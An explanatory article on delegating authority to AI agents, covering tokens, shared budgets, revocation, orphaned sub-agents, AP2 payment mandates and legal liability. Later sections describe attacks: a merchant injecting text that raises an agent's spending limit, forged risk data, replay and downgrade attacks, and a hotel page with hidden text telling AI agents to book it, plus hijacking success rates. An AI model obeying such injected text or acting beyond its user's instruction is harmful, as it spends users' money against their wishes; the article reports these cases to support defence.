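The security test covered six attacks, including widened permissions, expired tokens and forged signatures. Prakash tried each one 100 times, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The repetition adds little, since a signature check should give the same result every time. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks. The other two, a handover beyond the permitted depth and a handover without a reason, break rules that AIP introduces, so an ordinary token had no such rules to enforce. The test shows that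 the code follows its own rules. As Prakash acknowledges, AIP does not protect against an agent that misuses authority it legitimately received.

### Deciding whether to delegate at all

AIP limits what the travel company's agent can do, but the assistant still has to decide whether to give that agent the job. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind concentrate on this decision. In their account, the delegating agent transfers authority and responsibility along with the task, so it needs a reason to trust the recipient.

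They suggest considering, among other things, how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how much private information the task requires. A hotel search is easy to delegate on all three counts. Maya can inspect the results, poor ones do no harm, and the agent needs only dates and a price. A non-refundable booking calls for a more trusted agent or closer supervision. The assistant could also search for the hotel itself, which may take less work than checking the results of an agent it has never used.

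Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In a chain of agents, a wide zone lets small misunderstandings accumulate. For example, Maya asks for a hotel near the venue. Her assistant asks the travel company's agent for one within three kilometres, and that agent asks its helper for the cheapest room in the district. The chosen hotel might be across a river from the venue with no bridge nearby, even though every agent followed its instructions and stayed within its authority.

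Their remedy is to build agents that notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and check with the delegator or a person. This could catch the misunderstanding about the river, but it could also send Maya a stream of questions. The same kind of model that misunderstood the request would also be deciding when to ask.

The DeepMind paper presents a framework and includes no measurements of how well such agents work. According to Prakash, it also proposes Delegation Capability Tokens based on macaroons, but includes no protocol or reference implementation. Prakash's code and the DeepMind framework therefore cover different parts of the problem. A hotel could run AIP today, but AIP would not help it judge whether the assistant chose a sensible agent.

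### Two agents with one budget

A $900 limit set separately at the airline and the hotel lets one assistant spend $1,800, and sub-agents create the same problem. Suppose that before buying the flight, the assistant starts one sub-agent for the flight and another for the hotel, and gives each a $900 limit. Both limits satisfy the subset rule because neither exceeds the assistant's own, but together they allow $1,800, and ten sub-agents with the same limit could spend $9,000.

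Attenuation misses this because it compares what two agents may do without recording what they have already done. AIP has the same gap because its budget field only caps each token, and Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents.

Fixed shares of $270 and $630 would prevent this without communication between the sub-agents. But if the cheapest flight costs $300 and a good room costs $500, the flight agent fails even though the trip would have cost only $800. Moving $30 to the flight agent requires the coordination that the fixed shares were supposed to avoid.

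A shared balance is more flexible, but sub-agents can overspend it when their requests arrive together. If both read a balance of $900 at the same moment, each can conclude that its purchase is affordable. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend *atomic reservation*, in which the software checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. Once the hotel agent reserves $630, only $270 is available to the flight agent.

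*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies this to payments. The Authority Protocol, designed by their company, ChainIT, reserves part of the budget for a payment before issuing a credential that works once and only for that exact payment. A second request can't get a credential for money already reserved. The paper describes the vendor's own architecture, so it shows how such a system could work but provides little evidence of how well it works.

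Reserving money also creates a problem when a reply goes missing. The hotel agent reserves $630 and sends a booking, but the hotel's answer never arrives. After a minute the software times out and returns the money to the balance. Another sub-agent uses it to book a different hotel, and then the first booking goes through, leaving Maya with two rooms for $1,260.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty with shared budgets. In its design, a timeout never releases money. The $630 stays in quarantine until the hotel confirms the booking or reliable evidence shows that it didn't happen. If neither arrives, the system can write the money off permanently. The available, travelling, reserved, quarantined, spent and written-off amounts must always add up to the original $900.

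Retries need similar care. An ordinary program that repeats a request can attach the same identifier so that the hotel recognises the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It might split the stay into two bookings or try another website, and then the identifier no longer matches anything.

Zhu and Wang also show why a shared balance can't always remain available. If the network fails and the two sub-agents lose contact with each other and with the balance, neither can tell whether the other has spent the last $100. If both may spend it, they can overspend. The only safe way to let a disconnected sub-agent keep buying is to give it money beforehand that nobody else can use. Similarly, an agent that receives work by two routes has only $100 to spend if both routes lead back to the same $100.

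The paper proves that its design respects the budget, and reports tests with a model checker and with two programs that were deliberately crashed at awkward moments. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the reservations, so it doesn't cover a hotel that charges Maya's card directly.

Permissions, like spending, add up across agents. One sub-agent may be allowed to read Maya's passport and another to contact price-comparison sites. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they could expose her passport details. Muruaga's design keeps a history of the whole session and checks it before every action, so it can stop one sub-agent from sending out what the other has read. It also sets six limits for the session, including limits on handovers, irreversible actions and computing costs. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee depends on having adequate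 rules and deciding on one action at a time. Deciding this way would make hundreds of sub-agents wait in the same queue.

Maya makes two purchases, so she hardly notices this coordination. A company whose agents make thousands of small payments from several countries would notice the delay, and it could reasonably give each region its own share of the budget and accept that some money may go unused.

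### Withdrawing authority down the chain

At nine in the evening, the organisers cancel the conference. Maya withdraws the assistant's access, but the travel company's agent still has the narrower token it received an hour earlier. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires.

With a macaroon, the booking site can stop every token derived from grant 481 by refusing that identifier, which they all contain. It can't easily stop only one branch unless someone labelled the branches in advance. Biscuit tokens that many hotels check independently are harder to withdraw because every hotel has to be told. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) quotes the OpenID Foundation's description of revocation across such offline chains as "largely unsolved".

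AIP relies mostly on short token lifetimes. It recommends tokens that last less than an hour, and Prakash has left a full revocation system for a later version. Expiry gives less protection when the agent works faster. Parakhin multiplies the agent's call rate by the token's lifetime. If Maya withdraws an agent's authority just after it receives a 10-minute token, an agent that makes 10 calls a second can still make 10 × 600 = 6,000 calls before the token expires. A person clicking once every ten seconds could make 60 in the same time.

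The same agent would be less exposed under other arrangements:

| What services rely on | Most calls after withdrawal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-minute expiry | 6,000 | None beyond ordinary renewal |
| A 1-minute expiry | 600 | Ten times as many renewals |
| A withdrawal notice that arrives after 30 seconds | 300 | Every service must subscribe to notices |
| A credential that works for 50 calls | 50 | A renewal every 5 seconds |
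| A check with the issuer on every call | Only calls already in progress | 10 checks a second, and the issuer must be online |

The notices could use OpenID Shared Signals, a standard for sending security events between organisations. In Ganesan's design, the agent's authenticator subscribes to these notices and destroys the corresponding keys when an identity provider withdraws access. If a notice is lost, the service relies on expiry again, so notices can only supplement short lifetimes.

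Parakhin prefers to limit the number of calls a credential allows, because that limit holds however fast the agent works. In a simulation with 100 calls per unit of time and a token lifetime of 60 units, expiry alone let through 6,000 unauthorised calls. Sending out notice of the withdrawal reduced this to 500, and a 50-call credential reduced it to 50. Every run matched the formulas exactly, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not show how real services behave. If several services accept the same credential, they also need a shared count of its calls, which brings back the coordination problem of the shared budget.

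The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, since a single call can book a non-refundable room. Services could rely on the credential's expiry for searches, and check with the issuer that it is still valid before taking a booking.

Even immediate revocation can't undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang observe that withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. The hotel has to cancel the request, if it can. If the travel company's agent has already sent Maya's passport to a hotel, changing a token won't retrieve it.

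### Agents with more than one source of authority

Maya's employer may also use the travel company, and the employer's travel-desk agent may have separately authorised the hotel-search agent to work on her trip. If Maya's assistant then withdraws its own delegation, it isn't obvious what should happen to the hotel-search agent, or to the helper that compares prices for it.

A system that treats delegations as a tree would cut off the hotel-search agent and everything below it, even though the employer still wants the work done. A system that follows the chain only within one company could stop the assistant's own sub-agents but miss the ones the travel company runs.

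Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing a single delegation, which they represent as an arrow in a graph that connects all the agents. An agent remains authorised if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. For a graph G and a withdrawn delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are:

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one valid path reaches. Before the withdrawal, the hotel-search agent has a path from the assistant and another from the employer. The employer's path remains afterwards, so the agent and its helper keep working. Without the employer's delegation, both would lose authority, no matter which company runs them.

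When several parties withdraw authority at the same time, software must calculate the effects together. If the assistant and the employer both withdraw, software that examines each withdrawal separately will find a remaining path of authority each time and stop no one. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 such combinations in random graphs. In about 21% of them, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

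They also recorded 500 runs of agent workflows in LangGraph, a popular tool for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. The tree approach cut off the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and the approach limited to one company did so in 49%. VERA was right every time because its own rule defines the right answer. The useful result is how often the simpler methods differ from that rule, which depends on the workflows the team designed. The 500 runs cover only 25 different combinations of workflow and input, and in 13 of those some agent had more than one source of authority.

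A hotel can use signed evidence to check a withdrawal of authority without asking a central server. To stop anyone from hiding the employer's delegation, VERA requires the company that runs each agent to sign a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. With 2,000 agents, working out who loses authority took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signatures took about half a second. The hotel does both once per withdrawal, so they don't slow down every booking.

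Liu and colleagues rely on another system to deliver withdrawal notices, and the hotel will keep accepting the old authority until the notice arrives. They add this delivery delay to the token's lifetime when estimating exposure. In the earlier example, a 30-second delay would raise the maximum number of calls from 6,000 to 6,300.

Their rule also assumes that any one source of authority is enough. That may suit a hotel search, but if an agent requests Maya's passport, she would probably expect her refusal to override her employer's permission. Such cases need a rule that requires every party to agree. If an attacker has stolen the hotel-search agent's key, the agent should lose all its authority immediately, however many people still want its services.

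### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Maya's assistant crashes at midnight, but the travel company's agent is still running and holds a valid token. It is now an *orphaned agent*, a sub-agent that continues after the agent supervising it has stopped. At five past midnight it books a room. Meanwhile, the assistant restarts with no record of the handover, starts a new search and books another room.

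Something similar can happen without a crash. Zhou and Zhang mention sub-agents that keep working after the supervising agent has changed its plan. If the assistant decides that Maya should stay with a friend, the hotel search becomes pointless, but the agent doing it won't get that information unless the assistant sends it a message.

Stopping every sub-agent whenever its supervisor disconnects would be too strict, since Maya closed her laptop on purpose and expects the work to continue. One compromise is a *lease*, a permission that lapses unless the supervisor renews it. The assistant might renew the lease for the hotel search every five minutes. If the assistant crashes, the travel company's agent loses its authority within five minutes, and a brief network failure does no harm. Shorter leases stop orphaned agents sooner but interrupt more agents whose supervisors are working normally.

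A lease doesn't show what the orphan did before the lease expired. Zhu and Wang number each period of ownership and have the gateway reject requests that carry an old number. After the restart, the assistant's new search would have a higher number, so a late booking request from the orphan would fail. They warn against treating an old number as proof that an earlier booking didn't happen. The restarted assistant should check whether the hotel already has a reservation in Maya's name before making another.

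A sub-agent whose supervisor has crashed can keep running even without a credential. It may still use paid computing time, process personal data it already has, or start helpers of its own. The company that runs it therefore has to stop the program as well as withdraw the token, which requires a list of running sub-agents that survives the supervisor's crash.

Stopping an agent that another company runs depends on that company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and open networks with no central authority. An organisation can act directly on every agent only in the first kind, when it governs the system itself. The assistant's operator can stop its own sub-agents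 in seconds, but it can only ask the travel company to stop the hotel search. It should therefore give the hotel-search agent a short-lived token, so that the agent's access ends soon even if nobody at the travel company responds.

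## How a purchase is authorised and who answers for it

A short-lived token limits what an agent can do after something goes wrong, but it is poor evidence in a dispute over a purchase. Suppose Maya's card statement shows $630 for a hotel she doesn't remember choosing. She wants the money back, the hotel wants to keep it, and her bank never saw what she asked the agent to book. They need a record made at the time of the purchase that each can check without trusting the others.

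Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply such records. In AP2, a mandate is a signed statement of what a buyer has authorised. The current version, 0.2, has two kinds: a *Checkout Mandate*, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a *Payment Mandate*, which shows the payment companies what the agent may spend. Either kind can be *open*, setting limits before there is a basket, or *closed*, covering one finished basket.

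### Booking the hotel with AP2

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The travel company's agent can therefore search for hotels, but Maya's assistant has to make the purchase. Suppose the search produces three suitable hotels, and Maya lets the assistant book whichever still has a room at a good price that night. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the exchange for a buyer who has left:

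1. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate that lists the three hotels and the acceptable rooms, and an open Payment Mandate that caps the price at $630. Both contain the assistant's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. An approval screen, the *Trusted Surface*, shows Maya the contents. This screen must run on ordinary software with no language model in it. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
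3. Maya leaves. The assistant picks a room, and the hotel signs a Checkout, which is AP2's name for the final basket with its price and terms.
4. The assistant creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. It puts a hash of the hotel's signed Checkout in both and signs them with its own key.
5. The *Credential Provider*, perhaps Maya's digital wallet, checks the open and closed Payment Mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase.
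6. The hotel checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this Checkout.
7. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash of the mandate they received.

If Maya stays at the screen, she sees the finished basket and approves the closed mandates directly, so no open ones are needed.

The hash ties the documents together. If the hotel raises the price to $680 after signing, the new Checkout has a different hash, and the mandates no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief who copies the closed Payment Mandate can't attach it to another basket.

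The limits in Maya's open Payment Mandate might look like this:

```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 63000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "hotel-17", "name": "Example Hotel" } ] }
]
```

The maximum is in cents, according to AP2's field table, but the example beside it gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. Two developers who read different parts of the page could disagree about Maya's limit by a factor of a hundred.

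The payment companies see the amount, the payee, the card and the hash, but normally not the basket. This protects Maya's privacy. It also means that her wallet can enforce the $630 limit but cannot detect that the room is for the wrong month. AP2's date limit for payments controls when the money moves, not the nights of the stay. The hotel sees the dates, but it can reject the booking over them only if the open Checkout Mandate identifies the room in a way that includes the dates.

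AP2's standard limits for a basket are a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items, and "any decent hotel within two kilometres" doesn't fit either. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a merchant must treat a limit it doesn't recognise as failed. The merchant can then ask for Maya to come back and approve the finished basket. This is safe, but it defeats the purpose of delegating the purchase if she is asleep.

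Setting a single limit for the whole trip is also awkward. AP2 has a budget that counts earlier payments, so one wallet could cap the flight and hotel at a combined $900. But the item list has to match one basket exactly, and the airline and the hotel have separate baskets. Maya would probably have to sign separate mandates with separate limits, or permit repeated payments from one budget without listing the items.

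AP2 allows two ways of signing at step 2. Maya can approve the purchase with a credential in her own wallet, issued by a party the hotel trusts. Alternatively, the assistant's operator can get her consent on its own screen and sign with its own key. The second method is easier to set up, but the signature records only the operator's claim that Maya agreed, so it doesn't help much if she and the operator later disagree about what the screen displayed.

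### Other protocols for agent payments

AP2 records what a buyer authorised, but shops also need a way to list goods, accept orders and move money. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handles the shopping part. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the merchant's signed response, so what the buyer's side signs includes the merchant's signature. Under UCP, the mandates apply only when both sides declare support for them, so a merchant that hasn't adopted AP2 can still sell in the ordinary way.

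Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly deals with the agent's identity. It builds on Web Bot Auth's signed requests and helps a merchant tell an approved shopping agent from an unwanted bot. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it deals with what the customer authorised. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe announced in September 2025, standardises the checkout itself. The assistant fills in the merchant's order, and the merchant receives a payment token limited to that merchant, a set amount and a set period.

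x402 concerns how the money moves. Its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". A server answers a request with a price, the agent sends the request again with a signed payment, and the server delivers. This suits an agent that pays two cents for a page of hotel prices. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* reports that a foundation under the Linux Foundation now governs x402, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. It accepts payment types from cards to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

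| Protocol | What it mainly establishes | What the hotel still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is making the request | Exactly what Maya allowed |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | What Maya authorised | Whether it wants to deal with this agent |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The order and a limited means of payment | Whether the order matches Maya's request |
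| x402 | That payment accompanies the request | Whether Maya agreed to the purchase |

A merchant can combine these. AP2's published samples include a purchase that uses x402 for the payment, and a hotel can check the agent's signature before looking at its mandate. The payment method also affects how easily Maya can get her money back. Card networks have procedures for reversing a charge, while a completed stablecoin transfer usually has none.

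These designs are most likely to converge at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on authentication for agents and separate work on agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. It describes the two as compatible and says that Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Members from Amazon, Google and Okta co-chair the authentication group, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, both groups are still developing specifications, and members will evaluate and change the contributed protocols. Companies can implement AP2 0.2 now, but the eventual standard may differ from it.

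### Attacks on mandates

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, examines what happens in the first version of AP2 when a genuine mandate is used twice or in the wrong place. An attacker might find Maya's mandate in a debugging log and submit it again, or redirect it to another merchant through a shared payment processor. A mandate may also be reused without an attacker, if an assistant gets no reply and resends the booking.

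Their repair puts a checking service in front of the merchant. Each mandate contains a number that works once and a hash of its context:

```
context = SHA256(task + agent + merchant + scope)
```

The checking service recomputes the hash from the request it received. If someone redirects Maya's mandate to a different hotel, the hashes differ because the merchant has changed. If someone resubmits it to the same hotel, the context matches but the number has already been used.

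In simulations the service stopped every attack, while a version that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. The simpler version was bound to fail, because it lacked both of the checks that the attacks tested. The speed measurement is more informative. At 10,000 transactions a second, checking took about 3.8 milliseconds, so delay is not much of an objection. Failed bookings are a stronger objection, because the service uses up the number before it forwards the request. If the hotel's system then crashes, Maya has no room and a mandate that no longer works.

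AP2 0.2 has since closed part of this gap by requiring each closed mandate to match one Checkout. It offers less protection against a shopping agent that signs two closed mandates under the same open one. Under AP2's rules, the agent is not supposed to sign the second until it has received a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. If it does so anyway, Maya depends on the payment companies to refuse the overlapping mandates, which the rules allow but don't require.

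These repairs also do nothing about a mandate that was wrong when Maya signed it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested prompt injection against a shopping agent that used AP2's earlier mandates, points out that AP2 doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is reliable. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best demonstration of this in AP2's current version.

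In one scenario, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for at most $50 and leaves it to complete the purchase. A malicious merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent's software copies the $80 into the open mandate and, because the tool named no payee, leaves out the restriction on who may be paid. A second agent is supposed to catch such changes, but someone has loosened its instructions. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as headroom, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

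The system should not be excused because the user saw the $80 and so arguably authorised it. The original instruction was clear, and ordinary software could have compared the two numbers. Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule outside the model that text from a merchant can never raise a limit or remove a restriction. The approval screen should display the exact maximum, show clearly when any payee is allowed, and reject a maximum above the one the user gave.

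Another attack doesn't require a confused user. A thief with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent and attaches false risk information to the payment, claiming that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. In Google's sample code, the agent can edit this field and nobody verifies the source of the information, so the payment companies skip the check that would have exposed the thief. The fix is to accept risk information only if it is inside a signed mandate or comes from a named, authorised source. A third attack uses a web address that differs from the real one by one character to move the transaction to AP2's older version, which has weaker protection against replay. Comparing the addresses exactly prevents this.

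Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk. When eight independent participants scored a sample of the threats, 92.5% of their ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. This suggests that people apply the scoring method consistently, but it is little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. The team found no complete public AP2 system to test, so it attacked one it had built, and it reports no measurements of how well the repairs work. The scanner it wrote to find these weaknesses detected all the planted ones in one type of system but only half in another. In a system with several cooperating agents, the scanner missed the poisoned context that begins attacks like the one on the camera buyer.

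### What an audit record needs

AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the Checkout and checks that both mandates contain it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents show what the hotel offered, what limits Maya or her operator signed, and what the assistant accepted. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how an investigator obtains them.

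To reconstruct the wrong-month booking, the investigator would also need Maya's original words, the exact text on the approval screen, and the offers the assistant read before choosing. They would need the versions of the model and instructions in use, each request and reply with its time, and the result of every permission check. Without Maya's original words, the records could show an authorised stay in May but not that the conference was in March.

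Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar level of detail for companies. Their record of each grant of authority states who gave it, the agent, the purpose, the permitted counterparties, the limits, whether the agent may pass the authority on, and the conditions for withdrawing it. A separate record of each decision adds the version of the rules that applied, the approvals and the reasons for the result. The version matters because a manager may change an agent's limits on Tuesday, and an investigator who reads only the new rules could wrongly conclude that Monday's payment broke them. Refunds and disputes go into new records linked to the original, which stays unchanged.

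Evidence can be missing even when no one has tampered with it. Aviv and colleagues point out that after a company replaces its keys, its old signatures may be impossible to check unless someone has kept the old public keys and proof of who held them. Privacy rules may require a company to delete data needed in a later dispute. If Maya books through a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, even though the hotel set the price and terms.

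For longer chains, the IETF's Token Exchange standard can record which agent acted for which. The IETF's OAuth working group has also been developing Transaction Tokens to trace a request inside a company. When Maya's request reaches the travel company, the first service would obtain a signed internal token that identifies the user, the calling software and the transaction. Every later service would receive the same transaction identifier and could log it, so an investigator could match the entries. The token is meant for systems under one company's control, so the travel company and the hotel would still have to agree on how to connect their records.

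### Detecting changes to a log

The operator of Maya's assistant keeps the most useful log, and it also has a reason to alter it. A *hash-chained log* makes this harder. Each entry's hash includes the hash before it:

```
h1 = SHA256("Maya approves up to $630 in March")
h2 = SHA256(h1 + "Hotel offers three nights in May")
h3 = SHA256(h2 + "Assistant books the room")
```

If somebody changes "March" to "May" in the first entry, h1 changes, and so do h2 and h3. Anyone with a copy of the original h3 can see that someone has altered the log. But an operator with the only copy can edit the entry, recompute all three hashes and produce a chain that looks valid. It can also delete the last entry, and the earlier hashes will still be valid. The operator therefore has to give the latest hash to someone else, such as the hotel or a public log, soon after each entry. Website certificates already have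 such public logs, under the IETF's Certificate Transparency.

The chain protects entries from later changes. It can't show that an entry was true when the operator wrote it, or that the operator wrote down everything.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't settle whether Maya intended the purchase. It can show that the assistant took "near the venue" to mean three kilometres, but not whether Maya would have accepted that distance. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because the explanation it generates may not describe what led to the choice. Comparing the log with Maya's words is usually enough when an instruction is clear, such as a price or a month. If the instruction is vaguer, somebody has to decide what a reasonable assistant would have understood, which is as much a legal question as a technical one.

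### Whether an agent's purchase binds its user

The law settled part of this question before language models existed. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The hotel can therefore have a binding contract with Maya even though she was asleep when her assistant made it.

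These laws use the word "agent" loosely. In ordinary agency law, both the principal and the agent must be persons, and each must agree to the relationship. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, says that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be an agent in this sense. If a human travel agent ignored Maya's limit, she could sue the agent. Her assistant has no money and no legal duties, so she would have to pursue a company. The company that operates the assistant might count as her agent if it agreed to act for her and under her control, though its terms of service may well state that it does not.

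The official comments to the 1999 uniform act assume that an electronic agent works within its preset programming, but add that autonomous agents might appear and that courts could then interpret the act accordingly. The act also sometimes lets a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system undo the transaction, if the system gave no chance to correct the error. In the wrong-month booking, Maya's own software made the error, so it isn't clear that this protection covers her.

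Courts have so far been unwilling to treat software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling supports holding a company to what its own chatbot tells customers, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss when a customer's assistant misunderstands the customer.

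Singapore's highest court considered trades between programs in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the code, found no basis for cancelling the contracts, and held that the exchange had broken its agreement. Examining the programmer's knowledge and intent works for a program that always follows the same rules, but it is difficult to apply to Maya's assistant because the model's developers had no particular hotel, price or month in mind.

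### What card protections cover

Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. If a thief copies the assistant's payment token and books a room, Maya has a strong claim. If the assistant books the wrong month with a card she gave it for hotels, the bank will probably say she authorised the use. She could also dispute a charge for something the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, but the hotel is ready to provide the room in the Checkout.

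Maya can have less protection with a debit card. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, if a customer gives another person their card or code, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. An assistant isn't a person, so the rule doesn't clearly apply, but a bank could argue that Maya should get no more protection when her own software uses the card than when she gives it to a friend.

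Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider's record that someone used the payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. A valid AP2 mandate would be stronger evidence, particularly if Maya signed it with her own credential. If she was tricked into signing, as the camera buyer was, a court could find that she authorised the payment, but she could still have a separate complaint about how the merchant obtained her consent.

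### User, operator or merchant

There are good reasons to make Maya pay. She chose the assistant, set its limits and benefits when it finds a bargain. If she could cancel any purchase by blaming her software, hotels would have to treat every agent's booking as provisional or refuse agents. But this argument is much weaker when she gave a clear instruction and had no practical way to prevent the assistant's mistake.

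The operator can do more than the user to prevent mistaken purchases, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions and sees failures across thousands of customers. It can fix recurring faults and spread their cost through its prices. California now forbids a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the injured person must still prove the rest of the case. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover $630 spent on the wrong hotel room. The argument against operator liability is that users give vague instructions, and a company that had to pay for every disappointing hotel would either charge a lot or stop offering the service.

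Merchants already bear many losses from online card fraud, and a hotel can refuse a booking whose mandate fails its checks. It may also have caused the error with a misleading page. But it never saw Maya's instruction, so making it pay for a misunderstanding between her and her assistant seems unfair. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, offers a compromise, though it has no force until a country adopts it. It would stop a party from relying on an automated system's action if that party knew, or should have known, that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it. A hotel would have reason to suspect an error in a booking of 300 rooms for one traveller, but not in a booking for three nights in May.

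AP2's designers list the same candidates for liability and leave the choice to payment networks and the law. A sensible division would assign the loss according to what each party could have checked. If the hotel or wallet accepts a charge above the signed limit, it should bear the loss. If the purchase is within the limit but contradicts a clear instruction, the operator should bear it. If the assistant did what Maya asked and she has changed her mind, she should pay. Telling the last two cases apart requires her original instruction, which AP2 doesn't require a mandate to include. The operator, which is the company she would be suing, probably has the only full copy.

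## What happens when a trusted agent is tricked

A wrong booking is harder to sort out when somebody planned it. Suppose Maya decides to drive to the conference, so her assistant can spend the whole $900 on a hotel. One hotel's web page contains text that guests can't see, in the same colour as the background, instructing any AI agent that reads the page to book that hotel. The assistant books three nights for $850 and tells Maya it has found a good place to stay. The assistant's identity is genuine, its token is valid, and the price is under her limit.

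The owner of the page had no authority over Maya's money and didn't need any, because the assistant already had it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this kind of failure long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there.

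The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own directory permission, and couldn't specify which one to use for each file. He calls such a program a *confused deputy*. Making the compiler reject certain file names would have been a poor fix, because other sensitive files might appear later and some people had good reason to write to that directory. The engineers instead added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

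Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no access to the billing file could not have supplied one for that file. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens apply the same idea to online services.

In Maya's case the confusion is about instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, explains that this happens because agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the data for the task into one input. Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names, but a language model receives Maya's request and the hotel's text together, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat only her request as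 an instruction.

Capabilities would solve this if Maya had already chosen a hotel, since a capability for one hotel is useless at another. But she asked the assistant to choose, so it needs authority that works at many hotels, including the attacker's.

If the hidden paragraph had contained instructions to book a $5,000 suite or change the home address on Maya's account, a service that checks the token's limits could have refused, because those actions go beyond the authority she delegated. The $850 booking is within that authority, so it passes a permission check like any other booking, even though the hidden paragraph caused it.

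### How often attacks succeed

In a January 2025 post, CAISI reported tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, travel, chat and banking tools. The strongest existing attack hijacked it in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, designing them on some tasks and measuring their success on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

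Repeating an attack also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model is now two years old, so these rates are out of date. But the gap between 11% and 81% still shows how misleading a test can be if it uses only attacks the model's developer has already seen.

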